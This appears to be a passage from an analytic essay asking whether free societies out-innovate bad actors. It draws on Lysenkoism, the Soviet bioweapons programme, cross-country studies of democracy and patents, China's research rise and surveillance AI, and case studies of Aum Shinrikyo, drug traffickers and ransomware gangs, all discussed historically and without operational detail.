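The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon. Korolev and the leading Soviet engine designer quarrelled and stopped working together, and the programme never test-fired the complete first stage of its Moon rocket on the ground. All four launches of the rocket, between 1969 and 1972, failed. The American programme was also huge and centrally directed, which suggests that democracies can concentrate their efforts too, at least when voters are as frightened as Americans were after Sputnik.

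### Genetics under Lysenko

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, then promised the government that chilling seeds before sowing would produce much larger harvests. He also denied that genes exist and believed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that by 1935 the chilling technique had proved laborious or even harmful. Lysenko blamed this on enemies, which appealed to Stalin. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, died in prison in 1943.

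Lysenko kept making promises, and in 1948 he told Stalin that a new wheat would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. That August, at a meeting whose main speech Stalin had personally reviewed, the government made Lysenko's theory official doctrine. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or their rank. Geneticists could not work freely again until after 1964. The complete ban was therefore shorter than the twenty-five years Polanyi counted, although the persecution had begun in the 1930s.

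This is the clearest case of what the speed claim predicts. A ruler protected a wrong idea from criticism, and the country lost a generation of research in a field where it had been strong. It also supports the argument that rulers cannot tell in advance which subjects they will need, since Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA in 1953, in the middle of the ban.

Officials planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but according to Borinskaya and colleagues, they dropped the plan only because of the military importance of nuclear research. A review of *Stalin and the Bomb* quotes Holloway's conclusion that the bomb saved "a small island of intellectual autonomy". Physicists used this protection to help biologists. Some hired geneticists under false pretences, and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes were among more than 300 scientists who signed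 a letter against Lysenko in 1955. The Soviet Union's best weapons research thus depended partly on its rulers leaving physicists alone.

Cosmonaut's *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (2021), written by and for communists, objects to treating Lysenko as typical of Soviet science, citing its Nobel prizes and Sputnik. The objection is fair, because Lysenko's case shows how much damage a closed society can do to one subject but doesn't show the average damage across all subjects.

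### The secret biological programme

The damage to biology helped create the bloc's largest hidden project. By about 1970, Soviet biologists were far behind the West in genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the country's leaders, seems to have concluded that they would fund the work of catching up only if he promised them weapons. According to former colleagues, he said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but anyone who offered one weapon would get full support. Zilinskas cannot say whether Ovchinnikov made the remark.

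The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). These belonged to three ministries and to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, put the total staff at about 70,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, repeats his figure.

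Soviet officials hid the biological weapons programme from almost everyone, including most of their own general staff. Western governments had only poor intelligence about it until October 1989, nearly eighteen years after its expansion began, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated such programme any nation has undertaken.

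It is less clear that Soviet scientists made major discoveries. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of research after 1972 followed one already visible in the earlier American programme, and that American officials had been careless about what they published. The Soviets led the field largely because their main rivals had stopped working in it.

Secrecy also made it harder to correct a mistake. The KGB told the programme's scientists that the Americans were secretly continuing their own work. Soviet spies found no such programme, because none existed, but few people knew enough to challenge the claim and fewer could do so safely. American agencies had fed Moscow false reports of such a programme until 1971, although Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that these did not affect the Soviet decision.

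### How long the lead lasted

| Technology | First version | Soviet bloc version | Copying lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| IBM System/360 | United States, 1965 | Soviet Union, 1972 | 7 years |
| One-megabit memory chip | Japan, mid-1980s | East Germany, 1988 | About 3 years, for samples only |

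These lags reflect independent work as well as copying. Soviet physicists seem to have worked out the two-stage hydrogen bomb largely by themselves. The lag for the memory chip depends heavily on what counts as having a technology, since East Germany never managed to mass-produce it.

The same lag matters much more in some fields than in others. Suppose a country copies everything its rival does, four years late. If the technology improves by 3% a year, the copier's version is always about 11% worse, which it may hardly notice. But if performance doubles every two years, as it roughly did in computing, a seven-year lag leaves the copier with about one-eleventh of the performance. A lag matters less for nuclear weapons, because a bomb of a four-year-old design can still destroy a city. This may be the main reason copying worked well for the Soviet Union in weapons but badly in computers.

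In this example the copier also improves at the same rate as its rival while discovering nothing. A closed country's growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast it creates knowledge. The size of the gap is better evidence, and by 1989 the gap between the two Germanies was enormous, although they had been one country until 1945 and the East had stolen from the West for decades.

Some of that gap had causes other than a lack of free criticism. East Germany started in worse condition, and its planners wasted resources in ways that had little to do with censorship. The Soviet figures also have more than one possible explanation. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found in 1995 that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested in equipment and education. They could explain the slowdown without a fall in the rate of technical progress if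 Soviet factories were bad at replacing workers with machines. The bloc's record supports the view that closed societies learn more slowly on average, but it cannot separate the effect of silencing critics from the effect of abolishing markets.

The lag was also hard to predict. Gordin found that the people with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need close to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted about five years, which would have been almost exactly right if spies had not saved the Soviets a year or two. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviets tested their bomb eleven months later, so the CIA's error was nearly as long as the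 lag.

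## Political freedom and innovation across countries

East and West Germany are only one pair of countries, and East Germany lacked markets as well as free criticism. Studies of many countries can separate these causes better, because some dictatorships have markets and some democracies are poor. Several studies have tested the idea that freedom produces innovation, which some researchers call the Popper hypothesis. Their results depend on which freedom they measure, and on whether they compare countries with each other or each country with its own past.

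### Democracy and patents

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) studied 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. It measured the number of patents in each country, how often later patents cited them, and their originality, meaning how wide a range of technologies they drew on. It then compared how these measures changed in countries that became democratic with how they changed over the same years in countries that did not.

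Democracies produced more innovation than autocracies, but becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on any of the three measures. This suggests that something else, such as wealth, makes democracies more inventive.

The finding is weaker evidence against the speed claim than it seems. Many of the countries that became democratic in those years were poor and had hardly any patents before or after. The formerly communist ones lost much of their research funding at about the time they gained free elections. Political freedom may also take longer than a few decades to change how a country does science.

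Later studies found a positive effect. Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. Seo and Lee (2024), in *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?*, object that those patent figures include applications by foreigners, who often file in a country only because they want to sell there. They also criticise Gao and colleagues for using a method that doesn't suit counts, since patent numbers can't be negative and are often zero.

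Seo and Lee used US patents granted to inventors from 101 countries between 1997 and 2018, so that one patent office judged every invention by the same standard. Their estimates imply that democracies received about 47% more patents than autocracies with the same population, income, trade and research spending. When they compared each country with its own past, the difference fell to about 6%. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from lasting differences between countries, which democracy may not have caused.

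The 6% estimate could be too high or too low. Seo and Lee held income and research spending fixed, which may hide part of democracy's effect. Their statistical model also assumes much less random variation than patent counts usually have, so the estimate may be less certain than it appears.

Political stability may matter too. Seo and Lee describe a 2005 study of Latin America by Waguespack, Birnir and Schroeder, who found more patent applications under political systems that had lasted longer, whether or not they were democratic, though long-lived democracies did best. Inventors presumably care whether the government that grants a patent will still be there to enforce it. That gives stability a bigger role than Deutsch's account of static societies suggests, at least for inventions that people want to sell.

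### Freedom for scientists

Scientists may need the freedom to argue with each other more than they need elections. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) measures this narrower freedom with an index from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which asks experts how freely scholars in each country can research, teach and publish. Their 2023 post for LSE describes a dataset of 62.8 million patent applications from 157 countries between 1900 and 2015.

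A rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom increased patent applications by 41% two years later and citations per patent by 29% five years later, according to R&D Today. TUM (2024), a university press release, reports that the result held after accounting for general freedom in society and for the possibility that governments give universities more freedom because innovation is too low.

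Two years is suspiciously soon for this effect to appear, because companies file most patents and a newly free university will not have trained many new inventors by then. Countries often free their universities at the same time as they end a war, open their markets or rewrite their patent laws. Some of the 41% is probably due to those changes, and controlling for general political freedom would not remove all of their effect.

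In *Autocrats and the Academy*, Wig, Dahlum and Gjerløw used data on 13,000 universities and more than 20 million publications from 1950 to 2020 to show that autocracy significantly reduces a country's scientific output. The reduction is largest in the social sciences and humanities, and output is also lower in areas where opposition to the regime is strong. They argue that dictators weigh the economic and technological benefits of science against the threat it poses to them.

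*Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries* reaches a similar conclusion from data on universities, scientists and major discoveries since 1900. Countries with better political institutions produce more frontier research, both in total and for a given number of academics, and more Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. Event studies of countries whose institutions suddenly improved or deteriorated show the same pattern, so it does not simply reflect lasting differences between countries. Autocracies concentrate on fewer fields and excel in some of them.

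This is probably the best statistical support for the speed claim, since it measures discoveries per researcher as well as in total. It also fits the way defenders of the claim could explain away inventive dictatorships, by saying that they do well only where their rulers want results. But dictatorships fall furthest behind in fields that nobody would use to build a weapon, so a free country could have far better historians and sociologists than its enemy and no lead in rocket engines.

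### Growth without faster invention

If free countries learn faster, they should also grow faster. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) tests this with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Countries tend to become democratic after a recession, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of democracy with the effects of the recession. The paper therefore compares new democracies with countries that had similar income paths but stayed undemocratic. It also uses waves of democratisation, such as the one in Eastern Europe, to find cases in which a country's neighbours influenced when it became democratic.

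After 25 years, the new democracies had about 20% higher GDP per person than they would have had otherwise. The increase seems to have come mainly from more investment, schooling and health care. Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that democracy raised total factor productivity. Using three methods, they estimated the effect after 25 years at −3%, −12% and +7%, none of which is statistically distinguishable from zero.

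So democracy may make countries richer without making them more inventive. But productivity is a crude measure of discovery, because most countries raise it mainly by adopting technology from abroad. Extra wealth and schooling can also lead to discoveries later.

*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) extends this method to 2024 and separates hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, from full autocracies. It estimates that a hybrid regime costs a country about 20% of GDP per person. If the same applies to knowledge, a country that becomes slightly freer may not learn any faster, and a study that assumes each step towards freedom helps equally will give a misleading average.

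### What the numbers miss

Patents record inventions that somebody hopes to sell and is willing to describe in public. They leave out mathematics, most basic science and nearly all secret weapons research, so the Soviet biological weapons programme would barely appear in them. Governments can also raise the number of patents without adding much knowledge. Local governments in China had long subsidised patent applications, and in 2018 Chinese residents filed about 1.4 million there. The US patent office granted Chinese inventors fewer than 20,000 patents that year.

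Ideas also cross borders. Suppose scientists in an open country publish a discovery. Firms there turn it into ten patented products, and firms in a closed country do the same. A researcher who counts patents will conclude that the two countries are equally inventive. The comparison hides the benefit of openness because the closed country has received it too. This could partly explain why Gao and colleagues found no effect.

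None of these studies measures aims. They classify Britain in 1900 by how it treated people at home, not in its colonies, and they count a patent for a surveillance camera the same as one for a vaccine. They therefore test the institutional version of the speed claim. No cross-country dataset can show whether people who want to help others learn faster than people who want to hurt them.

### China

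China is the hardest current case for the speed claim to explain. The Communist Party censors the press, jails its critics and cannot lose power in an election. Yet within fifty years the country has gone from almost no presence in world science to the largest output of any country. *How Leadership & Research Is Driving China’s Tech Ascent* (Sahai, 2026) reports that Chinese scientists published fewer than 120 articles in international journals in 1978. It also gives the paper counts below, from a 2026 ranking by *Nature*.

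| Country | Papers | Population | Papers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59,472 | 1.4 billion | 42 |
| United States | 37,995 | 340 million | 112 |
| India | 3,620 | 1.46 billion | 2.5 |

Americans still publish more than twice as many of these papers per person, as we would expect if the institutional version of the claim were true. The comparison between India and China is harder to reconcile with it. India has been a democracy for almost all of its independent history, has about as many people as China, and was no poorer per person than China in 1978. Yet China now publishes about 16 times as many papers as India. One pair of countries cannot refute a claim about averages, but the freer country should have done better in a comparison like this.

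China also leads in subjects with military uses. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) reports the latest results from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department. For each of 74 technologies, ASPI counts the papers that rank among the 10% most cited. China published the most of these papers in 69 technologies between 2021 and 2025. In 2003–2007, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies covered by an earlier edition, according to Coughter's summary.

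ASPI rates 41 of the 74 technologies at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, meaning that China publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the next country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. Scientists everywhere can read published research, so "monopoly" is an odd word for a lead in it. The rating is more useful as a warning about where the experts will be in ten years.

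The Strategist says the tracker measures how intensively a country does research, not the current level of its technology. e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a reposted *Nature* news story, gives aircraft engines as an example. China ranks first in engine research, but its new airliner, the C919, flies on engines from a French-American company. Iran's ranking is an even better reason for caution, because Iran is in the top five in eight technologies and Japan in only three, yet few people would conclude that Iranian engineering is ahead of Japanese.

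The counts also depend on who cites whom, since a country with many researchers will have more highly cited papers if those researchers mostly cite each other. ASPI (2024) divides the credit for each paper according to where its authors work, so a Chinese scientist at Stanford adds to the American count.

Chinese research still involves more than copying. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) measured how often scientists combine pieces of knowledge in new ways, and found that China and Singapore had overtaken the United States and many western European countries. Britain and Canada were far behind. Many new combinations lead nowhere, but scientists can't produce them by copying alone.

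Singapore is not very free either. One party has governed it since before independence, and the government restricts the press and public protest. But its scientists are in close contact with the rest of the world, and The Strategist calls one of its universities the strongest research institution outside China. *The 1979 Iranian Revolution and the Lost Decade of Science* (2025) describes nearly the opposite case. Iran's research output has grown sharply since about 2000, but other scientists still cite it much less than Singapore's. The study attributes part of this to Iran's isolation from leading research groups abroad. The contrast is consistent with the First World War evidence on lost contact.

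### Surveillance and facial recognition

China's rulers may even speed up some research because they want to control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) stud ​ies this in facial recognition. The researchers collected nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, identified 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software, and matched these with reports of 9,267 protests and other episodes of unrest.

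Police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after local unrest. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, the economists used the weather, because a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest on a given day but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases.

Facial-recognition AI seems to have helped suppress protest. Weather that favoured protest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of the software, and each extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect by about a quarter. Security agencies that bought the software also hired fewer police officers, with a larger share of them in desk jobs.

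The firms benefited as well. Within two years of its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software products than it otherwise would have. The increase included commercial products, and firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other firms lost out. They suggest that contracts help partly by giving firms access to government data. One 2018 police contract was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

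These results count against the version of the speed claim that defines good actors by their goals, because working for the secret police did not make these engineers worse at writing software.

But the economists acknowledge that most of the products were small improvements, and they do not claim that repression is the main reason for China's success in AI. Security contracts in calm areas also led to more commercial software, so the money and the data may have mattered more than the repression. Free governments can provide money and data too. The Pentagon, for example, funded the research behind the internet.

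The firms also relied on work that others had published. Much of modern image recognition comes from neural networks that researchers in North America described openly. Four Chinese researchers in Beijing invented one of the most important later designs in 2015, but they worked in a Microsoft laboratory and published it for anyone to use. The study is therefore better evidence of how quickly a dictatorship can develop an existing technology than of whether it would have invented it. The same question arises about China's leading AI models, which remain some months behind America's.

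### Can the speed claim explain China?

Defenders of the claim can reply that China succeeded by becoming more open. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's government closed universities and sent scholars to work on farms. After his death, universities brought back entrance exams, and in 1978 Deng Xiaoping decided to send thousands of students abroad. The growth in research followed these changes, which supports the idea that freedom helps. Historians can document the reopening without looking at scientific results, so this reply is not an excuse invented after the fact.

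China may also owe some of its success to habits of criticism that its scientists learned abroad. ASPI (2023) estimated that researchers with postgraduate training in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand wrote about a fifth of China's high-impact papers. But by the same estimate, people without that training wrote about four-fifths, and China will depend less on foreign training as its own universities improve.

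A third reply is that a one-party state can find and fix some mistakes without elections, as China has done through local experiments. In 1978 farmers in a village in Anhui secretly divided up their collective land and grew much more food. Provincial officials tolerated the practice, other places copied it, and within a few years it was national policy. The government then tried foreign investment in a few coastal zones before extending it to other cities.

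The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang, who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*, examined more than 600 Chinese policy experiments since 1980. The government usually ran them in places that were already doing better than average, and local officials made unusual efforts during the trials. Beijing did not fully allow for either factor when it judged the results, so some policies looked better in trials than they turned out to be. Popper would have expected roughly this result when the people running an experiment want to please the people judging it.

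The three replies are hardest to reconcile with China's record since Xi Jinping took power in 2012. Over that period the party has tightened its control over universities, the internet and private companies, yet China has taken the lead in most of the technologies that ASPI tracks. If academic freedom affected research as quickly as Audretsch and colleagues estimate, China should already have slowed down, but at least by these measures it has not. Its scientists may still be benefiting from decades of rising investment and earlier openness, in which case the damage will appear later. Unless proponents of this explanation specify how much later, no amount of Chinese success could count against it.

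### When a free country restricts its own science

The speed claim also predicts that free countries will learn more slowly if they restrict their own researchers. *Can free academia withstand democratic backsliding?* (2025) reports that academic freedom has declined in 20 democracies or former democracies this century. Audretsch and colleagues estimated that the worldwide decline over a decade had already reduced patent applications by at least 4%. That estimate depends on the same large effect as their 41% estimate, so it may be too high.

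The United States is now the most important case. In 2025 its two main funders of basic research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), cancelled several thousand grants, many because of their subject matter. The Trump administration also proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40% and the NSF's by more than half. Unlike a general budget cut, cancelling a grant because of the words in it resembles censorship. But a general cut can do more damage, and counting only papers would not distinguish the effects of the two.

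American funding cuts can have had very little to do with China's growing lead so far, although The Strategist mentions them when explaining it. The Strategist's latest figures cover papers from 2021 to 2025, and most papers published in 2025 report work funded years earlier. China had already passed the United States in most of the technologies before the cuts began. The Strategist's broader argument about spending is more convincing. The publication expects China to overtake the United States in public research funding before 2028.

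There are early signs that scientists may leave the United States. In a March 2025 poll of *Nature* readers, about three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 American scientists who replied said they were considering it. People who want to leave are more likely to answer such a poll, and most people who consider emigrating stay where they are. Job applications are better evidence. In the first three months of 2025, scientists in the United States sent 32% more applications for foreign jobs through *Nature*'s careers site than a year earlier.

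In 2018 the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' undisclosed ties to China. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues found that, after the investigations began, American life scientists who had worked with people in China produced less influential research relative to those who had worked with people in other foreign countries. Some of the investigations may have protected valuable secrets, but the investigations also slowed scientists who had done nothing wrong.

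Where scientists go matters as much as how many leave. An American biologist who moves to Paris still works in an open society, so the United States loses a researcher but the free world as a whole may not. China also wants to attract some of these scientists, and in October 2025 it introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer.

Open societies can also reverse these decisions faster than closed ones. Courts restored some of the cancelled American grants within months, and Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts for 2026, whereas the Soviet ban on genetics lasted sixteen years. Even so, a laboratory that has dismissed its staff needs time to restart after its funding returns.

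## Terrorists, cults and criminals as innovators

Few people outside terrorist groups, murderous cults and criminal gangs dispute that these groups' aims are harmful. Studying them therefore allows a test that national data cannot provide of whether a group's aims affect how fast it creates knowledge.

The LessWrong commenter who compared governments with the mafia and armies with terrorists had such groups in mind. But armies seldom defeat terrorist groups. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki studied 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Of the 268 that ended without splintering, only 7% were defeated by military force, while 43% entered politics, 40% lost their key members to the police or intelligence agencies, and 10% won.

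The knowledge police need is mostly who the members are and where to find them. Size also affects the outcome, since groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time and groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. So when a state defeats a gang of fifty, we learn little about which side discovers things faster. We can learn more from a harmful group with plenty of people and money, such as one that operated in Japan in the 1990s.

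### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries, as Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara predicted an apocalypse and eventually decided that the cult should hasten it. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the cult spent millions more. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

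The biological attacks seem to have harmed nobody. The cult did make sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and made thousands ill, but fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team interviewed former members, including some on death row. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues concluded that the cult's hierarchy helped it start its weapons programmes but distorted its judgement of how they were going. Rank depended more on devotion and fundraising than on expertise. Leaders often exaggerated their own projects' progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

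Secrecy made the problem worse. The head of the biological programme lacked experience with the organisms he was trying to use, and he could not ask an outside expert for help. Members also knew they could be killed for disloyalty. In 1989 the cult killed a disillusioned follower who tried to leave.

The cult even ignored its own test results. Its first biological product had no effect on mice, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it did not become ill. The cult sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. After repeated failures, Bleek reports, Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. He could believe this without admitting that his organisation had made mistakes.

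The police in Japan, a free country, also made serious mistakes. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even so, occasional police action set the cult back. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult's leaders expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities.

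Aum is probably the best case for the speed claim among groups of this kind. Its members protected their leader's beliefs from criticism and did not correct their own mistakes for years. But they kept trying after each failure until one of their weapons worked. Bleek thinks their biological programme faced so many obstacles that removing any one would not have made it succeed, which suggests that a better-run group might have failed too.

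*A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (Security Debrief, 2011), by Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, draws a more alarming lesson from the same study. It argues that only luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics prevented much greater harm. A defender of Deutsch could answer that the beliefs that made Aum want to kill people also made it bad at science, so the strange dynamics were not luck. That seems right about Aum, but it is much less certain to be true of the next such group, since someone could want mass murder without believing that a guru is infallible.

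### Smugglers, bomb makers and ransomware gangs

Drug traffickers have a much better record of learning. In *From Pablo to Osama*, Kenney (2006) compared Colombian smugglers with terrorist networks and with the agencies pursuing both, and interviewed former traffickers. He attributes the smugglers' resilience partly to their ability to change what they do in response to experience, build the lessons into their routines and keep the routines that work. After the authorities destroyed Colombia's two largest trafficking organisations, the Medellín and Cali cartels, in the 1990s, many smaller groups took over and continued to supply cocaine.

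Roadside bombs in Iraq led to a similar contest after 2003. When American forces began jamming the radio signals that set off the bombs, insurgents switched to bombs that did not need radio. The Pentagon created an organisation to defeat the bombs and gave it about $18 billion between 2006 and 2011, yet the bombs caused more than half of American combat deaths in the war. The Americans were learning too, and insurgents had to plant several times as many bombs per casualty as they had at first. (Many Iraqis regarded the bomb makers as resisting an occupation, so this case is less clear-cut than Aum.)

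Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. In late 2019, after more victims had begun keeping backups, a gang called Maze started stealing the files first and threatening to publish them. Within a year, many other gangs were doing the same.

Some of these gangs resemble ordinary companies. Messages leaked in 2022 showed that one, Conti, had salaried staff, managers and a recruitment department. The leak came days after Conti announced its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the gang shut down within months. So disloyalty and political quarrels can hurt capable criminals too.

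### Learning without free criticism

The claim that good actors create knowledge faster than bad actors is based on the idea that error correction needs freedom to criticise. Smugglers do not publish their methods or invite objections, and people who criticise a drug lord may be killed, so these criminals' success needs another explanation.

*Stigmergy at the Edge* (2016) compares drug enforcement to Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix uses to break parts of its own system on purpose so that its engineers learn to make the whole more reliable. Likewise, when traffickers face a new stretch of border wall or a new law against money laundering, they try different ways around it. Those who choose badly end up in prison or dead, and others copy the methods that work.

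Suppose 100 smuggling groups use ten routes, with ten groups on each, and the police close nine of the routes. Ninety groups lose their cargo. If newcomers copy the other ten, almost the whole trade will soon use the open route, even though nobody has criticised anybody's ideas. This works only if many groups try independently, results come quickly and are easy to interpret, and newcomers can copy what succeeded. Drug smuggling meets all three conditions. Aum was a single group with one leader, and its members misread even clear results.

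Popper said that scientists can let their false theories die in their place. Smugglers who act on false theories often go to prison, and smuggling improves because those who remain free keep using the methods that worked. This way of learning is wasteful but does not require tolerance. It works only for problems that people can solve in small steps, each of which pays. It is unlikely to produce a new kind of weapon, because the intermediate steps of a long research project don't pay.

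Policing can make criminals look cleverer than they are. Brookings' *Drugs and drones* points out that law enforcement tends to remove the least competent traffickers and leave the most adaptable. If the police catch the least skilled half of the smugglers every year, the average smuggler still at large will be more skilled, even if none has learned anything. Anyone who claims that traffickers are especially good at adapting, as Task & Purpose's *Why The Enemy Is Good At Innovation* does, needs to allow for this.

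Small groups do have advantages over government agencies, however. A smuggler who wants to change a route may need to persuade two or three people, while a police force that wants to respond may need a budget, a contract, a judge's approval and the cooperation of other agencies. Some of this is ordinary bureaucracy, which dictatorships have too. But judges and auditors are there to stop officials from abusing their power or wasting money. These checks help an open society correct its errors, but they also make its police slower to adapt to criminals.

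Defenders can sometimes defeat a whole criminal method instead of countering each new trick. Brookings cites anti-theft devices, which greatly reduced car theft, and safe rooms on ships, which together with naval patrols greatly reduced Somali piracy. In both cases the criminals could see what had changed but could not find a practical way around it. A large, inventive society can therefore beat a small, agile gang if it installs its inventions widely.

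### Malevolent creativity

Psychologists have studied whether the wish to hurt someone makes people less inventive. In 2008 David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley introduced the term "malevolent creativity" for creativity that people deliberately use to harm others. They applied it to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argued that a harmful new idea becomes less useful once its targets understand it. Just over an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, passengers on the fourth hijacked plane, who had learned of the attacks by phone, fought back.

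Later researchers ran experiments, usually with less violent scenarios. In *Failure to reappraise*, participants imagined that they had helped renovate a neighbour's flat for money and that the neighbour then denied agreeing to pay. They had to think of as many original ways to take revenge as they could. In *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?*, Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues (2020) gave a task of this kind to 105 students. Students who produced more ideas on an ordinary creativity test also did better on the revenge task, as did those who were more antagonistic by temperament or angrier when the experiment began. Each of the three factors helped predict the scores independently of the other two.

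In the disagreement about the brilliant villain, these results favour Pinker over Deutsch, since people seem to use much the same ability for harmful ideas as for harmless ones. But part of the link may come from how the tests work. Both reward people who produce a lot of ideas quickly. *The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity* describes a version in which the total score is:

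score = z(number of ideas) + z(originality) + z(harmfulness)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a person scores above or below the average. Someone with a long list of mild, familiar ideas can get the same score as someone with one original and vicious idea.

The experiments also provide little evidence about people who devote years to harming others. Deutsch's argument was about getting stuck on long projects, which tasks lasting a few minutes cannot test. The harms studied are small too. For example, a questionnaire in *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* measures how often people make up lies, think about revenge or have ideas for pranks.

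The most important limitation is that having an idea is only the first step. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) points out that researchers have almost exclusively measured whether people have harmful ideas, not whether they judge them well, choose them or carry them out. Aum would have done very well on a test of having ideas, but it lacked a reliable way to find out which ones were any good. Its members were interested in plasma guns that could atomise people and mirrors several miles wide that would focus sunlight from space, and some visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines.

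### Inventing, adapting and using

A trafficker who flies cocaine in an ordinary small plane is using a method others developed. If he removes the seats to carry more fuel and flies low to avoid radar, he is adapting it. To invent something, he would have to come up with a method nobody had before. All three take some knowledge, but harmful groups seem to be much better at using and adapting than at inventing.

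| Group | What others had invented | What the group changed |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin, which German chemists discovered in 1938 | Very little |
| Al-Qaeda in 2001 | Airliners and flight training | Combined hijacking with suicide attacks |
| Colombian traffickers | Planes, boats and submarines | Routes, hiding places and the design of vessels |
| Iraqi bomb makers | Military explosives and consumer electronics | How they set off the bombs |
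| Ransomware gangs | Encryption and digital currency | How they put pressure on victims |

Some of the entries in the right-hand column are ingenious. In 2000, Colombian police found traffickers building a submarine in a warehouse near Bogotá, high in the Andes. But navies had used submarines for most of a century by then. The police also found documents in Russian at the warehouse, and the traffickers seem to have needed foreign engineers.

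The speed claim predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for the claim because small groups of every kind invent little. A bakery with 100 well-meaning employees will probably never discover anything that changes the world, and most religious groups with 10,000 members do no scientific research. A fair test would compare harmful groups with harmless ones that had the same size, skills and money and were trying equally hard to invent something. Nobody seems to have done this.

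Harmful groups can also use technology developed by governments. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted hospitals across England using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and lost control of. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, but criminals could use the leaked tool too. AI may make such reuse easier.

A group that borrows its methods depends more on what other people have already made available than on how fast it learns. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen writes that Aum sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and that developing them is probably far easier now. If he is right, a cult as badly run as Aum could do much more damage today without being any better at correcting its mistakes.

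## Whether faster knowledge gives protection

If a cult as badly run as Aum Shinrikyo could do more harm today with weapons that others developed, good actors need to make discoveries faster than bad actors and also turn them into working defences before somebody attacks.

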